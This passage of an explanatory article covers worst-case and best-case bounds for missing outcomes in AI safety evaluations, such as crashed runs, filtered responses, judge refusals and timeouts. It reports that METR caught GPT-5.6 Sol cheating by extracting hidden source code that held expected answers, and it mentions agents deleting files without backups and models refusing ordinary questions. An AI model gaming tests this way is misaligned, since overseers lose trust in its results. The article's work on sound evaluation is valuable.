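# Worst-case and best-case bounds for missing outcomes in safety evaluations of AI systems

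## What counts as a missing outcome in a test of an AI system?

A safety evaluation of an AI system is a series of test runs in which evaluators count how often the system does something they defined as unsafe beforehand. The count is rarely complete. Software crashes, a company's filter cuts the model off partway through, the model assigned to grade the run refuses, or a person steps in before the run ends. The evaluators then have to report a rate for the whole set of runs without knowing some of the outcomes.

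One way to handle missing outcomes without guessing what they were is to calculate the rate twice. The best-case bound counts every missing case as safe, and the worst-case bound counts every missing case as unsafe. The rate from a complete record must lie between them. Evaluators must first decide which runs lack an outcome, which is harder than the arithmetic because it depends on what they set out to measure.

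### Trials, outcomes and the unsafe rate

A simple test of an agent, a language model with tools that let it act on a computer, illustrates most of the terms used here. A user asks the agent to delete a data file but to back it up first. The next 84 messages are about other subjects, such as the literature of Kyoto and Bauhaus architecture. The user then asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file, without repeating the backup instruction. The agent does the job safely if it makes the backup before deleting the file. If it deletes the file without a backup, it breaks an instruction that still holds, and the data may be permanently lost. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 103 scenarios of this kind and ran them on seven models to study how agents lose track of safety instructions from much earlier in a conversation.

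Each planned run of such a scenario is a trial, whether or not it produces a result. The unsafe event is whatever the evaluators decided beforehand to count as dangerous. In this scenario, it is an attempt to delete the file before a backup of that file exists. The definition has to specify exactly what counts as an attempt. Shen and colleagues count a valid deletion call that reaches the tool as unsafe even if the tool then returns an error. The outcome of a trial is whether the unsafe event happened. The unsafe rate is the fraction of all n planned trials that ended, or would have ended, in the unsafe event.

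Suppose the evaluators plan 200 trials. In 170 of them the agent does nothing unsafe, in 10 it tries to delete the file without a backup, and 20 give no usable result. Then n = 200, the number of known unsafe trials is k = 10, and the number of missing outcomes is m = 20. The missing share, m/n, is 10%. The unsafe rate is (10 + u)/200, where u is the unknown number of missing trials that would have ended in the unsafe event. Evaluators who divide by 180 instead of 200 are dropping the missing trials. Statisticians call this complete-case analysis, and it can make the system look safer than it is.

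The same runs can be used to measure more than one kind of unsafe event, each with its own denominator. When the conversation was long and the user did not repeat the instruction, GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs. Shen and colleagues also define a narrower event, GHOST (Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns), in which the agent completes the task unsafely in that condition but completes the matched task safely when the user does repeat the instruction. They found it in 11.5% of 515 matched pairs. If one run in a pair is lost, the pair's outcome is missing unless the surviving run already rules the event out.

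### How an outcome goes missing

Some trials never start. When OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini in 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, it ran only 477 of them because of infrastructure problems, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities. The remaining 23 tasks are 4.6% of the set, and a reader who sees only a percentage score cannot tell that they are missing. Other trials start and then crash, for instance when the sandbox (the sealed-off computer in which the agent works) runs out of memory.

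Companies that serve a model over the internet may run filters that end a response when its content looks dangerous. Whether such a provider block counts as a missing outcome depends on what the evaluators want to measure. If they are testing the product with its filter, the block is part of the product's behaviour and the outcome is known. If they want to know what the model would do without the filter, the outcome is missing, because the block stopped the response before they could observe it.

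An outcome is also missing when a trial runs to the end but is never scored. Many evaluations leave the scoring to a judge, a second language model that reads the record of a run and returns a verdict in a fixed format. The program that collects the verdicts may be unable to parse the judge's output, either because the judge got the format wrong or because it declined to answer. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects judges, warns against combining the two cases, because a program that counts refusals as parsing errors will report a formatting problem that does not exist.

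Refusals by the judge are a particular problem in safety evaluations because the material is often of the kind that models learn to decline. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, reports a clear case. The judge, Claude, refused to score two of the six safety items for every model tested, whatever the model had answered, so a third of the category had no outcome. The software averaged the four scored items, and the original report did not flag the gap. The developers left the scores unchanged, since these already covered only the judged items, and changed the report to show the number of scored items in each cell and the number of refusals by the judge.

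A lost or incomplete log can be more harmful than an empty field because a judge may still return a verdict. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) compared verdicts on records that lacked some of the agent's tool calls with verdicts on the same records with those calls restored. In the shorter of two record formats, Claude Opus 5 flagged 2 of 30 erroneous steps when calls were missing and 20 of 30 when they were restored. GPT-5.6 Luna made the opposite mistake, flagging 23 of 30 comparison steps as errors in the incomplete records and only 7 in the restored ones. Neither judge's responses identified the missing calls. The instructions told the judges to use only the record provided, so the results don't show that a judge would miss a gap if asked to look for one. Still, a recorded verdict is weak evidence that the outcome was observed, and the study recommends checking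 each record directly against its source.

A person may also take over from the system, or a protective mechanism may stop it, before the outcome is visible, which makes the trial an unresolved episode.

### The question decides the classification

A missing outcome is easy to confuse with a bad outcome that the evaluators observed, most often when a trial times out. If the agent in the file test lists the contents of the folder, thinks for a long time, and hits the time limit, the evaluators know that it failed to finish the task in the time allowed. They also know that it did not attempt an unsafe deletion within the limit. But they may care about a deployment with no such limit, and want to know whether the agent would have deleted the file without a backup had it carried on. That outcome is missing, because the trial ended too early to observe it. Statisticians call the quantity a study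 sets out to estimate its estimand, and the same trial can be complete for one estimand and missing for another.

| How the trial ended | Task finished within the limit? | Unsafe deletion within the limit? | Unsafe deletion if there were no limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit, after the agent had only listed files | No | No | Missing |
| Sandbox crash before the agent's first action | Missing | Missing | Missing |
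| Sandbox crash just after the agent deleted the file without a backup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervisor took over before any deletion call | Missing | Missing | Missing |

As the third row shows, a fragment of a run can be enough to establish that the unsafe event happened, because nothing the agent does afterwards undoes it. Shen and colleagues explicitly count a run as unsafe once the agent has made a prohibited move, even if a later action repairs the damage. A fragment that contains nothing unsafe establishes much less. Evaluators who discard every crashed run without reading its log therefore lose some unsafe outcomes that the logs record.

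*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed how agents fail on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It kept trials that ended in a pass, a completed but wrong answer, or a timeout, and excluded the rest. It graded the timeouts on whatever state the agent had left behind. Of the graded timeouts, 11.8% passed, so marking every timeout as a failure would have mislabelled those trials.

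Buchanan and colleagues filtered out all other infrastructure errors before calculating anything. These included provider interruptions, authentication errors, sandbox crashes and setup timeouts, all of which can occur before the agent produces any result. The filtered trials made up roughly 27% of the upstream total. The filter is defensible in a capability benchmark that breaks down how agents fail at tasks, and Buchanan and colleagues report its size. But an evaluator who used the same filter in a safety test would have a missing share of 27%, more than twice the 12.4% of runs that GPT-5.5 completed unsafely in the long-conversation test.

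The same study also shows that whether a timeout counts as a missing outcome depends on the estimand. At the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher with one harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) than with another. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the limit to as much as 32 times the original, most of the gap closed. Many of the slower harness's failures were runs that would have succeeded with more time. Such a run is a failure if the evaluation measures what the agent achieves in the time allowed, but a missing outcome if it measures what the agent can achieve at all. Here the researchers could obtain the missing outcomes by letting the agent run longer.

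### A classification that covers every run

Shen and colleagues keep every run and assign each to exactly one of five classes. The classes depend on whether the agent completed the task and whether it crossed the safety boundary. If it did neither, they also depend on whether it made meaningful progress or stopped for a stated safety reason. The percentages below come from the condition with a long conversation and no repeated instruction.

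| Class | Task complete? | Boundary crossed? | GPT-5.5 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | Yes | No | 76.3 | 3.5 |
| Unsafe completion | Yes | Yes | 12.4 | 25.0 |
| Safe non-completion (safe progress or a deliberate halt) | No | No | 10.9 | 21.2 |
| Unsafe attempt | No | Yes | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Execution failure (no meaningful progress) | No | No | 0.4 | 50.1 |

They considered a more familiar measure, the share of safe runs among completed tasks, but declined to make it a primary metric because incapability or indiscriminate blocking can inflate it. An agent that refuses 95 tasks out of 100 and completes the other five safely would get a perfect score. The measure can also make a model look less safe than its rate across all runs would. Llama-3.1-8B crossed the boundary in 25.2% of all its runs, but it completed only 28.5% of them, and about 88% of those completions were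 unsafe. GPT-5.5 completed nearly nine runs in ten, so its two unsafe rates are close, at 14.0% of completed runs and 12.4% of all runs.

Because the scheme assigns every run to a class, one class, execution failure, has to include everything that went wrong. It covers malformed tool calls and inactivity, and as the definition is worded, it would also cover a run cut short by a provider outage. Each agent also had at most five model iterations per run. If the question is whether the agent crossed the boundary within those limits, the answer for every execution failure is known to be no. However, half of Llama-3.1-8B's runs are in this class, and they provide almost no evidence of what the model would have done to the file if it had produced valid calls. An evaluator who wanted to know this would have to re-examine the class and mark much of it as missing.

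### Known behaviour, disputed label

A recorded outcome can also be wrong. One Terminal-Bench task had a pass rate of 5% across all agents, which rose to 80% after Buchanan and colleagues repaired its tests. Counting missing cases differently does not correct such an error. Sometimes evaluators also know what the system did but cannot decide how to classify it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had run on the same agent harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted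 hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts. Under its standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts made the estimate so imprecise partly because the suite has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of its 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR found that without the cheating attempts it had no data for several informative long tasks.

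None of these outcomes was missing at first, because METR had the detected attempts on record. The three rules are different ways to label those attempts, and the second creates missing outcomes by treating observed trials as if they had never happened. That would be reasonable if the question were whether the model could have solved the task honestly, because a run in which it cheated leaves this open. If the question is whether the model solved the task as set, the run is a failure. If the question is how often the model breaks the rules, the same run is a clear observation of the unsafe event.

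### Three mechanisms of missingness

The reason an outcome is missing also matters, and statisticians distinguish three mechanisms. To describe them, we write Y for the outcome of a trial (1 if unsafe, 0 if safe), X for the recorded facts about the trial, such as the type of task, and M for whether the outcome is missing (1 if missing, 0 otherwise).

Outcomes are missing completely at random if Pr(M = 1 | Y, X) is the same for every trial. The lost trials are then a random sample of the planned ones, so losing them makes the estimated rate less precise but does not bias it. A power cut at the data centre comes close to this if the evaluators were running their trials in shuffled order.

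Outcomes are called "missing at random" if, once X is fixed, the probability that an outcome is missing doesn't depend on Y: Pr(M = 1 | Y, X) = Pr(M = 1 | X). Suppose file tasks run in a heavy sandbox that crashes in 20% of trials, while email tasks crash in 2%. Suppose also that among file tasks, a crash is equally likely whether or not the agent would have skipped the backup. If file tasks are also more dangerous, the completed trials make the system look safer than it is. The evaluators can correct this by calculating the rate for each type of task and weighting each rate by the number of trials planned for that type.

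Outcomes are missing not at random if, among trials with the same recorded facts, the probability that the outcome is missing still depends on Y. A filter that cuts off the agent as it starts to write a destructive command would have this effect, because the missing outcomes would come from the trials that were heading for the unsafe event. This kind of missingness is also called informative, and reweighting by recorded facts can't correct for it.

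It is not always obvious which mechanism a real case falls under, as Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) inadvertently show in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. They simulated all three mechanisms to test a method for estimating the ability of models. For the first, they deleted entries at random, and gave slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as real-world counterparts. For the third, they picked test items at random and deleted every wrong answer to them. The counterparts they gave for this included items that trigger a model's safety mechanisms, so safety refusals appear under both. In a safety evaluation, the third mechanism is much more plausible for refusals, because a refusal is a reaction to content, and the content is usually what makes a trial dangerous.

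The evidence from judges is similar. In *JudgeSense*, one judge declined a quarter of the items in a test of relevance while another, given identical prompts, declined none, and the study concludes that the verdicts are not missing at random. Technical errors can also cluster on particular items. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a study of judges that score software agents, found that the first 15 failed calls to its Gemini judge fell on nine software issues. After a further pass of up to ten attempts, seven failures remained, all on three issues. If the errors had been random, the retries should have cleared nearly all of them.

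*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on agents' tool calls, excluded the approximately 3.3% of its judge calls that still gave no verdict after two retries. The paper argues that these failures were spread evenly across task structures and difficulty levels, so there was no reason to expect bias. That is reassuring about those two features, but neither it nor any other analysis of the recorded data alone can show that the missing verdicts would have resembled the others. Evaluators can refute the claim that outcomes are missing completely at random by finding a recorded feature that predicts missingness. But they would need the missing outcomes to tell whether missingness depends only on recorded data or also on the outcomes themselves.

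## Why can dropping failed trials make a system look safer?

Evaluators who drop missing trials in effect assume that those trials were unsafe at the same rate as the known ones. If the missing trials were unsafe more often, the reported unsafe rate is too low. Simple algebra gives the size of the error.

### The bias identity

Let p be the unsafe rate among all planned trials, a the rate among the known trials and b the rate among the missing trials. The missing share is m/n, as before. The planned trials are a mixture of the two groups, so

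p = (1 − m/n) × a + (m/n) × b

Subtracting a from both sides gives the bias identity:

p − a = (m/n) × (b − a)

The left side is the bias, which is the true unsafe rate minus the rate that evaluators report after dropping failed trials. If it is positive, the system looks safer than it is. On the right side, b − a is how much higher the unsafe rate is among the missing trials than among the known ones. Evaluators can calculate a and the share of trials that are missing, but they don't know b. The bias is zero only if no outcomes are missing or the two groups have the same unsafe rate.

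Suppose evaluators plan 500 trials of an agent. The agent does nothing unsafe in 470, the unsafe event happens in 5, and 25 give no usable outcome. Dropping the 25 gives an unsafe rate of 5/475, or about 1.05%. If 15 of the 25 would have ended in the unsafe event, the true rate is 20/500, or 4%, almost four times the reported one. The identity gives the same difference between the two rates. The missing share is 5% and the missing trials have an unsafe rate of 60%, so the difference is 0.05 × (60 − 1.05), or about 2.95 percentage points.

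Dropping the 25 failed trials makes the system look safer even if far fewer than 15 of them were unsafe. If just one was unsafe, the true rate is 1.2%, above the reported 1.05%. If none were, the true rate is 1.00%, slightly below the reported rate.

### Why missing trials are often the dangerous ones

The identity holds regardless of why outcomes are missing, but the reason affects whether the missing trials are more dangerous than the known ones. A filter that cuts off harmful text and a supervisor who takes over because the agent seems about to do harm both remove the trials that the evaluators wanted to count.

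Provider refusals can also cluster on material that few people would expect a model to refuse. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a study of how models answer moral questions, software flagged 4.30% of the main trials as refusals, and the vast majority came from two veterinary questions. The average rate alone would not have revealed this concentration. The study left the two questions out of its main panel and analysed them separately.

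Time limits remove long runs, which give an agent more steps and so more chances to do something unsafe. Readers often can't tell how many runs this affects. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a survey of agent evaluations, found 79 that do not distinguish running out of budget from failing the task.

Some tests stop early by design. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) examines how safely agents act when evidence they need is missing. Its boundary test tries combinations of omitted evidence until one leads to an unsafe result or it has tried them all. Untried combinations have no outcome. In one setting, the number of completed records with a critical omission ranged from 1,020 to 3,060.

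A rule of this kind could mislead. Suppose two scenarios have ten combinations each, and an agent is unsafe in every combination of one scenario and in none of the other. Testing stops after one trial in the dangerous scenario but covers all ten combinations in the harmless one. Pooling the completed trials gives 1 unsafe result in 11, or 9%, although the agent is unsafe in half of the 20 combinations. *EpiSEM-Bench* gives the uneven coverage as a reason to match the combinations before comparing settings.

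A refusal can also be part of the behaviour under test. If evaluators test whether a model treats social groups equally but filter out refusals before scoring, they can't detect whether the model refuses more often for one group than another. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) documented unequal refusals in Llama 3.1 8B on two datasets. The paper presents this only as proof that the problem exists, since data from one model can't show how common it is.

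### When the test itself causes the gaps

In the relevance test of *JudgeSense*, the judge reads a query and picks the more relevant of two passages from a collection of COVID-19 research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined a quarter of these calls, Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none, so the study attributes the refusals to Sonnet's safety behaviour rather than to the benchmark.

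Analysing only the items that the judge answered can bias the results. The researchers deliberately vary the wording of the instruction, and that wording can change whether the judge answers. Statisticians call this error selection on a post-treatment variable.

Suppose a judge that always answered would give the same verdict under two wordings on 95% of 80 ordinary items but on only half of 20 sensitive ones. Its consistency across all 100 items would be 86%. If one wording leads it to decline all 20 sensitive items, only the ordinary items have two verdicts to compare, so the measured consistency is 95%. The judge looks more stable even though it declined a fifth of the items under that wording. A safety evaluator makes the same mistake by adding an adversarial prompt and then dropping the runs that a provider blocked because of that prompt.

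To check whether the three judges differed only because they had answered different items, the study repeated the comparison on the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. The estimates moved by less than 0.01. This check compares the judges on the same items, but it also leaves out the items Sonnet declined, so it can't show how Sonnet would have judged them.

The study calculated bounds for those items. Sonnet's consistency score could lie between 0.486 and 0.746, depending on how the 130 pairs without a known result would have turned out. That range covers only the refusals. Sonnet also gave many answers that the software could not parse, 32.7% in one arm of the wording comparison and 12.2% in the other. The study counted these as disagreements instead of dropping them, and it does not treat Sonnet's relevance result as evidence about wording.

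### A measured example: runs that hit a time limit

Usually nobody knows how the dropped trials would have scored. An exception is Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), which scored runs that another team might have dropped. The harness stopped any run that reached five hours, and the normal scoring program graded whatever files the agent had produced. The stopped runs made up 3.8% of the total and averaged 20.7 points out of 100, against 33.2 for the runs that ended earlier.

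The bias identity works for average scores as well as rates. The capped runs, 3.8% of the total, averaged 20.7, and the rest averaged 33.2, so the mean over all runs is 0.038 × 20.7 + 0.962 × 33.2, or about 32.7. If Sun and colleagues had dropped the capped runs, the mean would have risen to 33.2, an increase of 0.038 × 12.5, or just under half a point.

Agents hit the cap more often on hard tasks, in 6.4% of runs in the hardest of the three tiers against 3.1% in the easiest. But the capped runs also scored lower within every tier, so difficulty explains only part of their lower scores. Dropping them would raise the mean in each tier by 0.26 to 0.36 points. An evaluator who dropped them and reweighted the results by tier would therefore still have more than half of the original error.

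The error also varies between harnesses. The last column of the table is the share of capped runs multiplied by the difference between the two mean scores.

| Harness | Share of runs that hit the cap | Mean score, capped runs | Mean score, other runs | Rise in mean after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus | 4.4% | 0.0 | 35.8 | 1.58 |
| Gemini CLI | 4.2% | 3.3 | 35.4 | 1.35 |
| Claude Code | 4.5% | 22.0 | 40.1 | 0.81 |
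| OpenClaw | 5.7% | 21.3 | 29.3 | 0.46 |
| Codex | 2.0% | 35.1 | 36.8 | 0.03 |

OpenClaw hit the cap most often, but dropping capped runs would raise Terminus's score more than three times as much as OpenClaw's, because Terminus's capped runs scored zero. So the share of missing runs alone is a poor guide to the size of the bias.

These are capability scores, and a low score doesn't mean that an agent acted unsafely. Part of the gap also comes from the cap, since some agents might have earned more points with more time. Still, an error of half a point, which hardly matters when the mean is 33, would be nearly half of a reported unsafe rate of 1.05%.

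### When dropping makes a system look worse

If the missing trials are safer than the known ones, b − a is negative, and dropping them makes the system look more dangerous than it is. This can happen when evaluators discard trials in which the agent did very little. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone and classified their behaviour at risky moments as safe action, unsafe action or no relevant action. In a subset of 200 cases, the agents on average took no relevant action in 35.3% and acted unsafely in 13.0%. An evaluator who discarded the inactive cases would report an unsafe rate of 13.0/64.7, or about 20%.

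The researchers then withheld the screenshots that show the agents the phone's screen. Inactivity rose to 77.0%, and the unsafe rate fell to 4.1% of all cases. About 18% of the cases in which the agents acted were still unsafe, so they had hardly become more careful. The rates across all cases correctly measure how often the agents did something unsafe, and dropping the inactive cases overstates that danger. But the drop from 13.0% to 4.1% is not evidence that agents without screenshots make safer choices.

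Records from real use can overstate danger too, because people tend to report failures and not the times an agent finishes its work without trouble. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists 487 records of problems with AI agents. Of the 202 that it classes as in-the-wild incidents or safety failures, 179 (89%) involved harm that had actually occurred, compared with 5 of the 285 responsible disclosures and research demonstrations. Because of this reporting bias, the 89% is not an estimate of how often agents cause harm.

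When the unsafe event is rare, dropping failed trials can understate the true unsafe rate by much more than it can overstate it. The unsafe rate among the missing trials can't be below zero, so dropping them can overstate the true rate by at most (m/n) × a. It also can't be above one, so dropping them can understate the true rate by at most (m/n) × (1 − a). In the 500-trial example, these limits are about 0.05 and 4.95 percentage points. The phone agents, by contrast, acted unsafely often enough for dropping to overstate their rate by a large amount.

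### Are exclusions harmless if there are only a few?

The bias can never be larger than the missing share, m/n, but evaluators need to compare that limit with the unsafe rate they are trying to measure. A 5% missing share, for example, is nearly five times a reported rate of 1.05%. If the missing trials are r times as likely to be unsafe as the known ones, the true rate is 1 + (m/n) × (r − 1) times the reported rate. With 5% missing, the true rate is double the reported one when r is 21. In the 500-trial example, this would take only five or six unsafe trials among the 25 missing ones.

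The share of missing data also depends on whether one counts single answers or whole profiles. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to a Llama model, first in its default state and then with instructions to adopt a persona. The default runs produced 37 refusals among 1,500 answers, or about 2.5%. However, the study scored a personality factor only if at least 14 of its 16 items had valid answers, and it excluded the whole profile if any factor fell short. This rule removed 5 of the 15 default profiles, or a third. The persona runs used to test a high level of a trait contained no refusals, so only the default side of the comparison lost profiles.

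A high overall rate of usable results can hide a much lower rate for one model. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models to judge short texts that differed only in the name of the person described. About 98% of the 4.1 million planned judgments came back usable, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 the share was only 69.6%.

Törnberg excluded the missing responses, arguing that exclusion creates no directional bias unless refusals correlate with the outcome. This is correct and restates the bias identity, but it is harder to establish that refusals don't correlate with the outcome. Törnberg points out that the prompts asked about the text, not the author's identity, and that refusals were rare in most of the models. Rare refusals only keep the missing share small, however, and three models had low completion rates. Törnberg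 advises more caution about those three but notes that their results point in the same direction as the others.

### Are exclusions harmless if the cause was technical?

Evaluators also defend exclusions by saying that the failures were technical and unrelated to the system's behavior. To say this, they need to know the cause, which is not always clear from the record. In the methods section, Törnberg suggests that the low completion rates in the names experiment reflect trouble with the required output format, but a note under the list of models attributes them to safety filters on tasks about negative attributes, such as whether a person is lazy or uses drugs. Judgments lost to formatting trouble may well resemble the rest, whereas any lost to the filters would come from the questions where harmful stereotypes matter most.

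The opposite confusion can also occur. In the study of moral questions, the software flagged 121 refusals for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In 118 of them, the model had engaged with the question but declined to answer on a numeric scale, so these were not provider blocks.

A failure with a purely technical cause can still depend on what the agent was doing. For example, a sandbox can run out of memory because of the programs the agent starts in it. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allocations of computing resources, and scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Up to three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented spurious failures, which supports the defence. Beyond that point, it helped agents solve tasks they previously couldn't. The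 sandbox's resources therefore affect which approaches succeed, and crashes may be more common in runs where the agent tried something unusually demanding.

Sun and colleagues left timeouts out of their breakdown of why agents fail because they attributed timeouts to constraints of the environment rather than to the agent's reasoning. That may be a sensible way to classify causes, but their scores show that it would be a poor reason to treat the runs that timed out as typical.

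The better response is to test whether the exclusions affect the result, though some tests are weak. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, excludes refusals and unreadable answers, then repeats the analysis with each gap filled by the most common answer to that item. In a safety test, the most common outcome is usually the safe one. In the 500-trial example, this method would count all 25 missing trials as safe and give a rate of 1.00%, which would seem to confirm the reported 1.05% no matter how many of the missing trials were unsafe.

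Researchers can also check whether the models with the most refusals produce the most extreme results. In the study of moral questions, they did not. The largest biases appeared where fewer than 1% of answers were refusals, which makes it less likely that refusals created the finding. However, this check does not show how the models would have answered the questions they refused.

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a more convincing test. When the test set-up rather than the agent decided a run's outcome, the researchers repeated the run on a clean account, and every repeat gave a result by the second attempt. They also audited all 1,910 exchanges between the agents and a simulated user. The simulated user had made the wrong decision in 11% of cases, and the researchers excluded results that these errors had affected. When they put all of those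 results back, no agent's completion or trust rate changed by more than 0.8 percentage points.

A change of that size would still matter for an unsafe event that occurs in 1% of runs, but the researchers measured the effect of their exclusions rather than assuming it was small. They could do this because the excluded runs had recorded outcomes. The same measurement isn't possible for trials that crashed before the agent acted, because they have no outcomes to add back.

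## How are the bounds calculated for one system?

Evaluators can use the counts they have to put upper and lower bounds on the true rate, even though they can't correct the reported rate without knowing how many of the missing trials were unsafe.

### From the counts to an interval

With k known unsafe trials and u unsafe ones among the m missing, the unsafe rate is

p = (k + u)/n

Evaluators don't know u, but it has to be a whole number from 0 to m. Setting it to 0 gives the best-case bound and setting it to m gives the worst-case bound, so

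k/n ≤ p ≤ (k + m)/n

In the 500-trial example, with 5 known unsafe trials and 25 missing outcomes, the unsafe rate is between 1% (5/500) and 6% (30/500).

The width of the interval is (k + m)/n − k/n = m/n, the share of trials that are missing. It doesn't depend on k. If two agents each lost 25 of 500 trials, their intervals are equally wide, even if one has 5 known unsafe trials and the other has 200. Evaluators can therefore calculate the width before they score any trials.

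The interval is also sharp, which means that no narrower one follows from the same counts. The true rate would be 6% if all 25 missing trials were unsafe and 1% if all were safe. The evaluators would have seen the same counts in both cases, so an upper bound below 6% or a lower bound above 1% could be wrong. The counts fit all 26 possible rates (1.0%, 1.2%, 1.4% and so on up to 6.0%) equally well. A narrower interval therefore requires an assumption about the missing trials.

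Dropping the missing trials is the extreme case, since it narrows the interval to a single point. That point always lies inside the interval. The rate after dropping is a = k/(n − m), which we can rearrange as

a = k/n + a × (m/n)

So *a* equals the best-case bound plus *a* times the width. In the example, *a* is 1.05%, so the reported rate is about one hundredth of the way from the best case to the worst. When the unsafe event is rare, dropping the missing trials gives almost the same answer as assuming they were all safe.

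If a judge labels unsafe trials as safe, k is too low and the true rate can be higher than the worst-case bound.

### Where the method comes from

The bounds entered econometrics through work on surveys. In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, Manski (1989) considered how to estimate an average when researchers draw people at random but observe the outcome for only some of them. He showed that if the outcome has a known minimum and maximum, researchers can bound the average without assuming that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones or modelling how they went missing, which were the usual approaches in economics.

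Manski's 1988 discussion paper applies the bounds to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 now had a home, and could not locate the other 42. The share of men who had a home was therefore between 21/106 (20%), if none of the missing men had one, and 63/106 (59%), if all of them did. Dropping the missing men gives 21/64, or 33%. The interviewers located only 14 of the 31 women in the survey, so the interval for women is wider, from 10% to 65%.

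Manski considered both intervals informative because they rule out a large part of the range from 0% to 100% without any assumption about who went missing. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) credits Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey with a related proposal in 1954. They calculated the largest error that a survey estimate could have if nobody knew why some people had not answered. But by 1977 Cochran was downplaying the idea because the calculated errors were too large to be useful.

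Cochran's objection partly applies to safety evaluations too. Evaluators usually lose a much smaller share of their trials than the 40% of men missing from the Minneapolis survey, but they are also trying to measure much smaller rates. An interval from 1% to 6% is only 5 percentage points wide, but its upper bound is six times its lower bound. Manski answers that a wide interval correctly describes what the data can show, and that using a strong assumption to get a single number makes the result more precise but less credible.

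In *Nonparametric Analysis of Randomized Experiments With Missing Covariate and Outcome Data* (2000), Horowitz and Manski extended the approach to experiments that are missing background data on participants as well as outcomes, and showed that these bounds are sharp too. In a test of an agent, this could happen if a log were corrupted and evaluators could recover neither the outcome nor the type of task.

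### Comparing the interval with a release limit

Suppose a company decides before the test that it will release the agent only if the unsafe rate is no higher than some limit. The interval from 1% to 6% leads to a different verdict for each of three limits.

| Release limit | Where the limit falls | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Below the whole interval | Fails |
| 2% | Inside the interval | Undecided |
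| 8% | Above the whole interval | Passes, as far as missingness is concerned |

With a limit of 0.5%, the agent fails even if all 25 missing trials were safe, because the five known unsafe trials already put the rate at 1%. Finding out what happened in the missing trials would not change that result. With a limit of 8%, the agent passes even if all 25 were unsafe.

With a 2% threshold, the verdict depends on the 25 missing trials. The agent passes only if at most five of them were unsafe. Dropping these trials would have hidden this, because the reported rate would have been 1.05%, well below the threshold.

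Evaluators can sometimes learn more by calculating a separate interval for each type of task. Manski calculated separate intervals for the homeless men by income, measured as the weekly pay of the best job they had ever had. The interval was 24% to 55% for men who had earned $50 a week and 23% to 66% for men who had earned $600. The second interval was wider because the better-paid men were harder to find again.

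For the agent, suppose that 100 of the 500 trials were file tasks and that most of the crashes happened there.

| Type of task | Trials | Known unsafe | Missing | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tasks | 100 | 3 | 20 | 3% | 23% |
| Other tasks | 400 | 2 | 5 | 0.5% | 1.75% |
| All tasks | 500 | 5 | 25 | 1% | 6% |

The overall bounds are the averages of the bounds for each type, weighted by the number of trials, so splitting the trials by type doesn't narrow the overall interval. But if the company applies its 2% limit to each type separately, the verdict is no longer undecided, because the system fails on file tasks even in the best case and passes on the other tasks even in the worst case.

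### Scores between zero and one

Some evaluations grade harm on a scale instead of counting unsafe events. A judge might give each trial a score from 0 for harmless to 1 for the worst harm the test allows. The best case assigns 0 to every missing score and the worst case assigns 1. If 190 of 200 trials have scores and those scores add up to 38, the average for all 200 is between 38/200 and 48/200, or 0.19 and 0.24. Averaging only the 190 scored trials gives 0.20. The width of the range is again the missing share, 5%. On a scale with a different minimum and maximum, the width is the missing share times the length of the scale. If higher scores mean safer behaviour, the best case uses the maximum score and the worst case uses the minimum.

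A partial record of a trial can tighten its bounds. Suppose one of the ten runs crashed after the agent had leaked a document, and any run with such a leak scores at least 0.4 under the scoring rules. That trial's score is then between 0.4 and 1, so the best-case average rises from 0.19 to 0.192.

The method can't give a finite worst-case bound on an average when the outcome has no maximum. If evaluators want to estimate how much money an agent loses its users on average, a single missing trial could in principle hide a loss of any size, so the worst-case bound is infinite. Manski had the same problem with wages and solved it by bounding a different quantity. Evaluators can likewise bound the share of trials in which the agent loses more than, say, $10,000. Each trial either exceeds that amount or doesn't, so a missing loss counts as only one trial however large it is. Evaluators can repeat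 the calculation for several amounts to bound the whole distribution of losses, even though they can't bound its average.

### Measures that need several trials to succeed together

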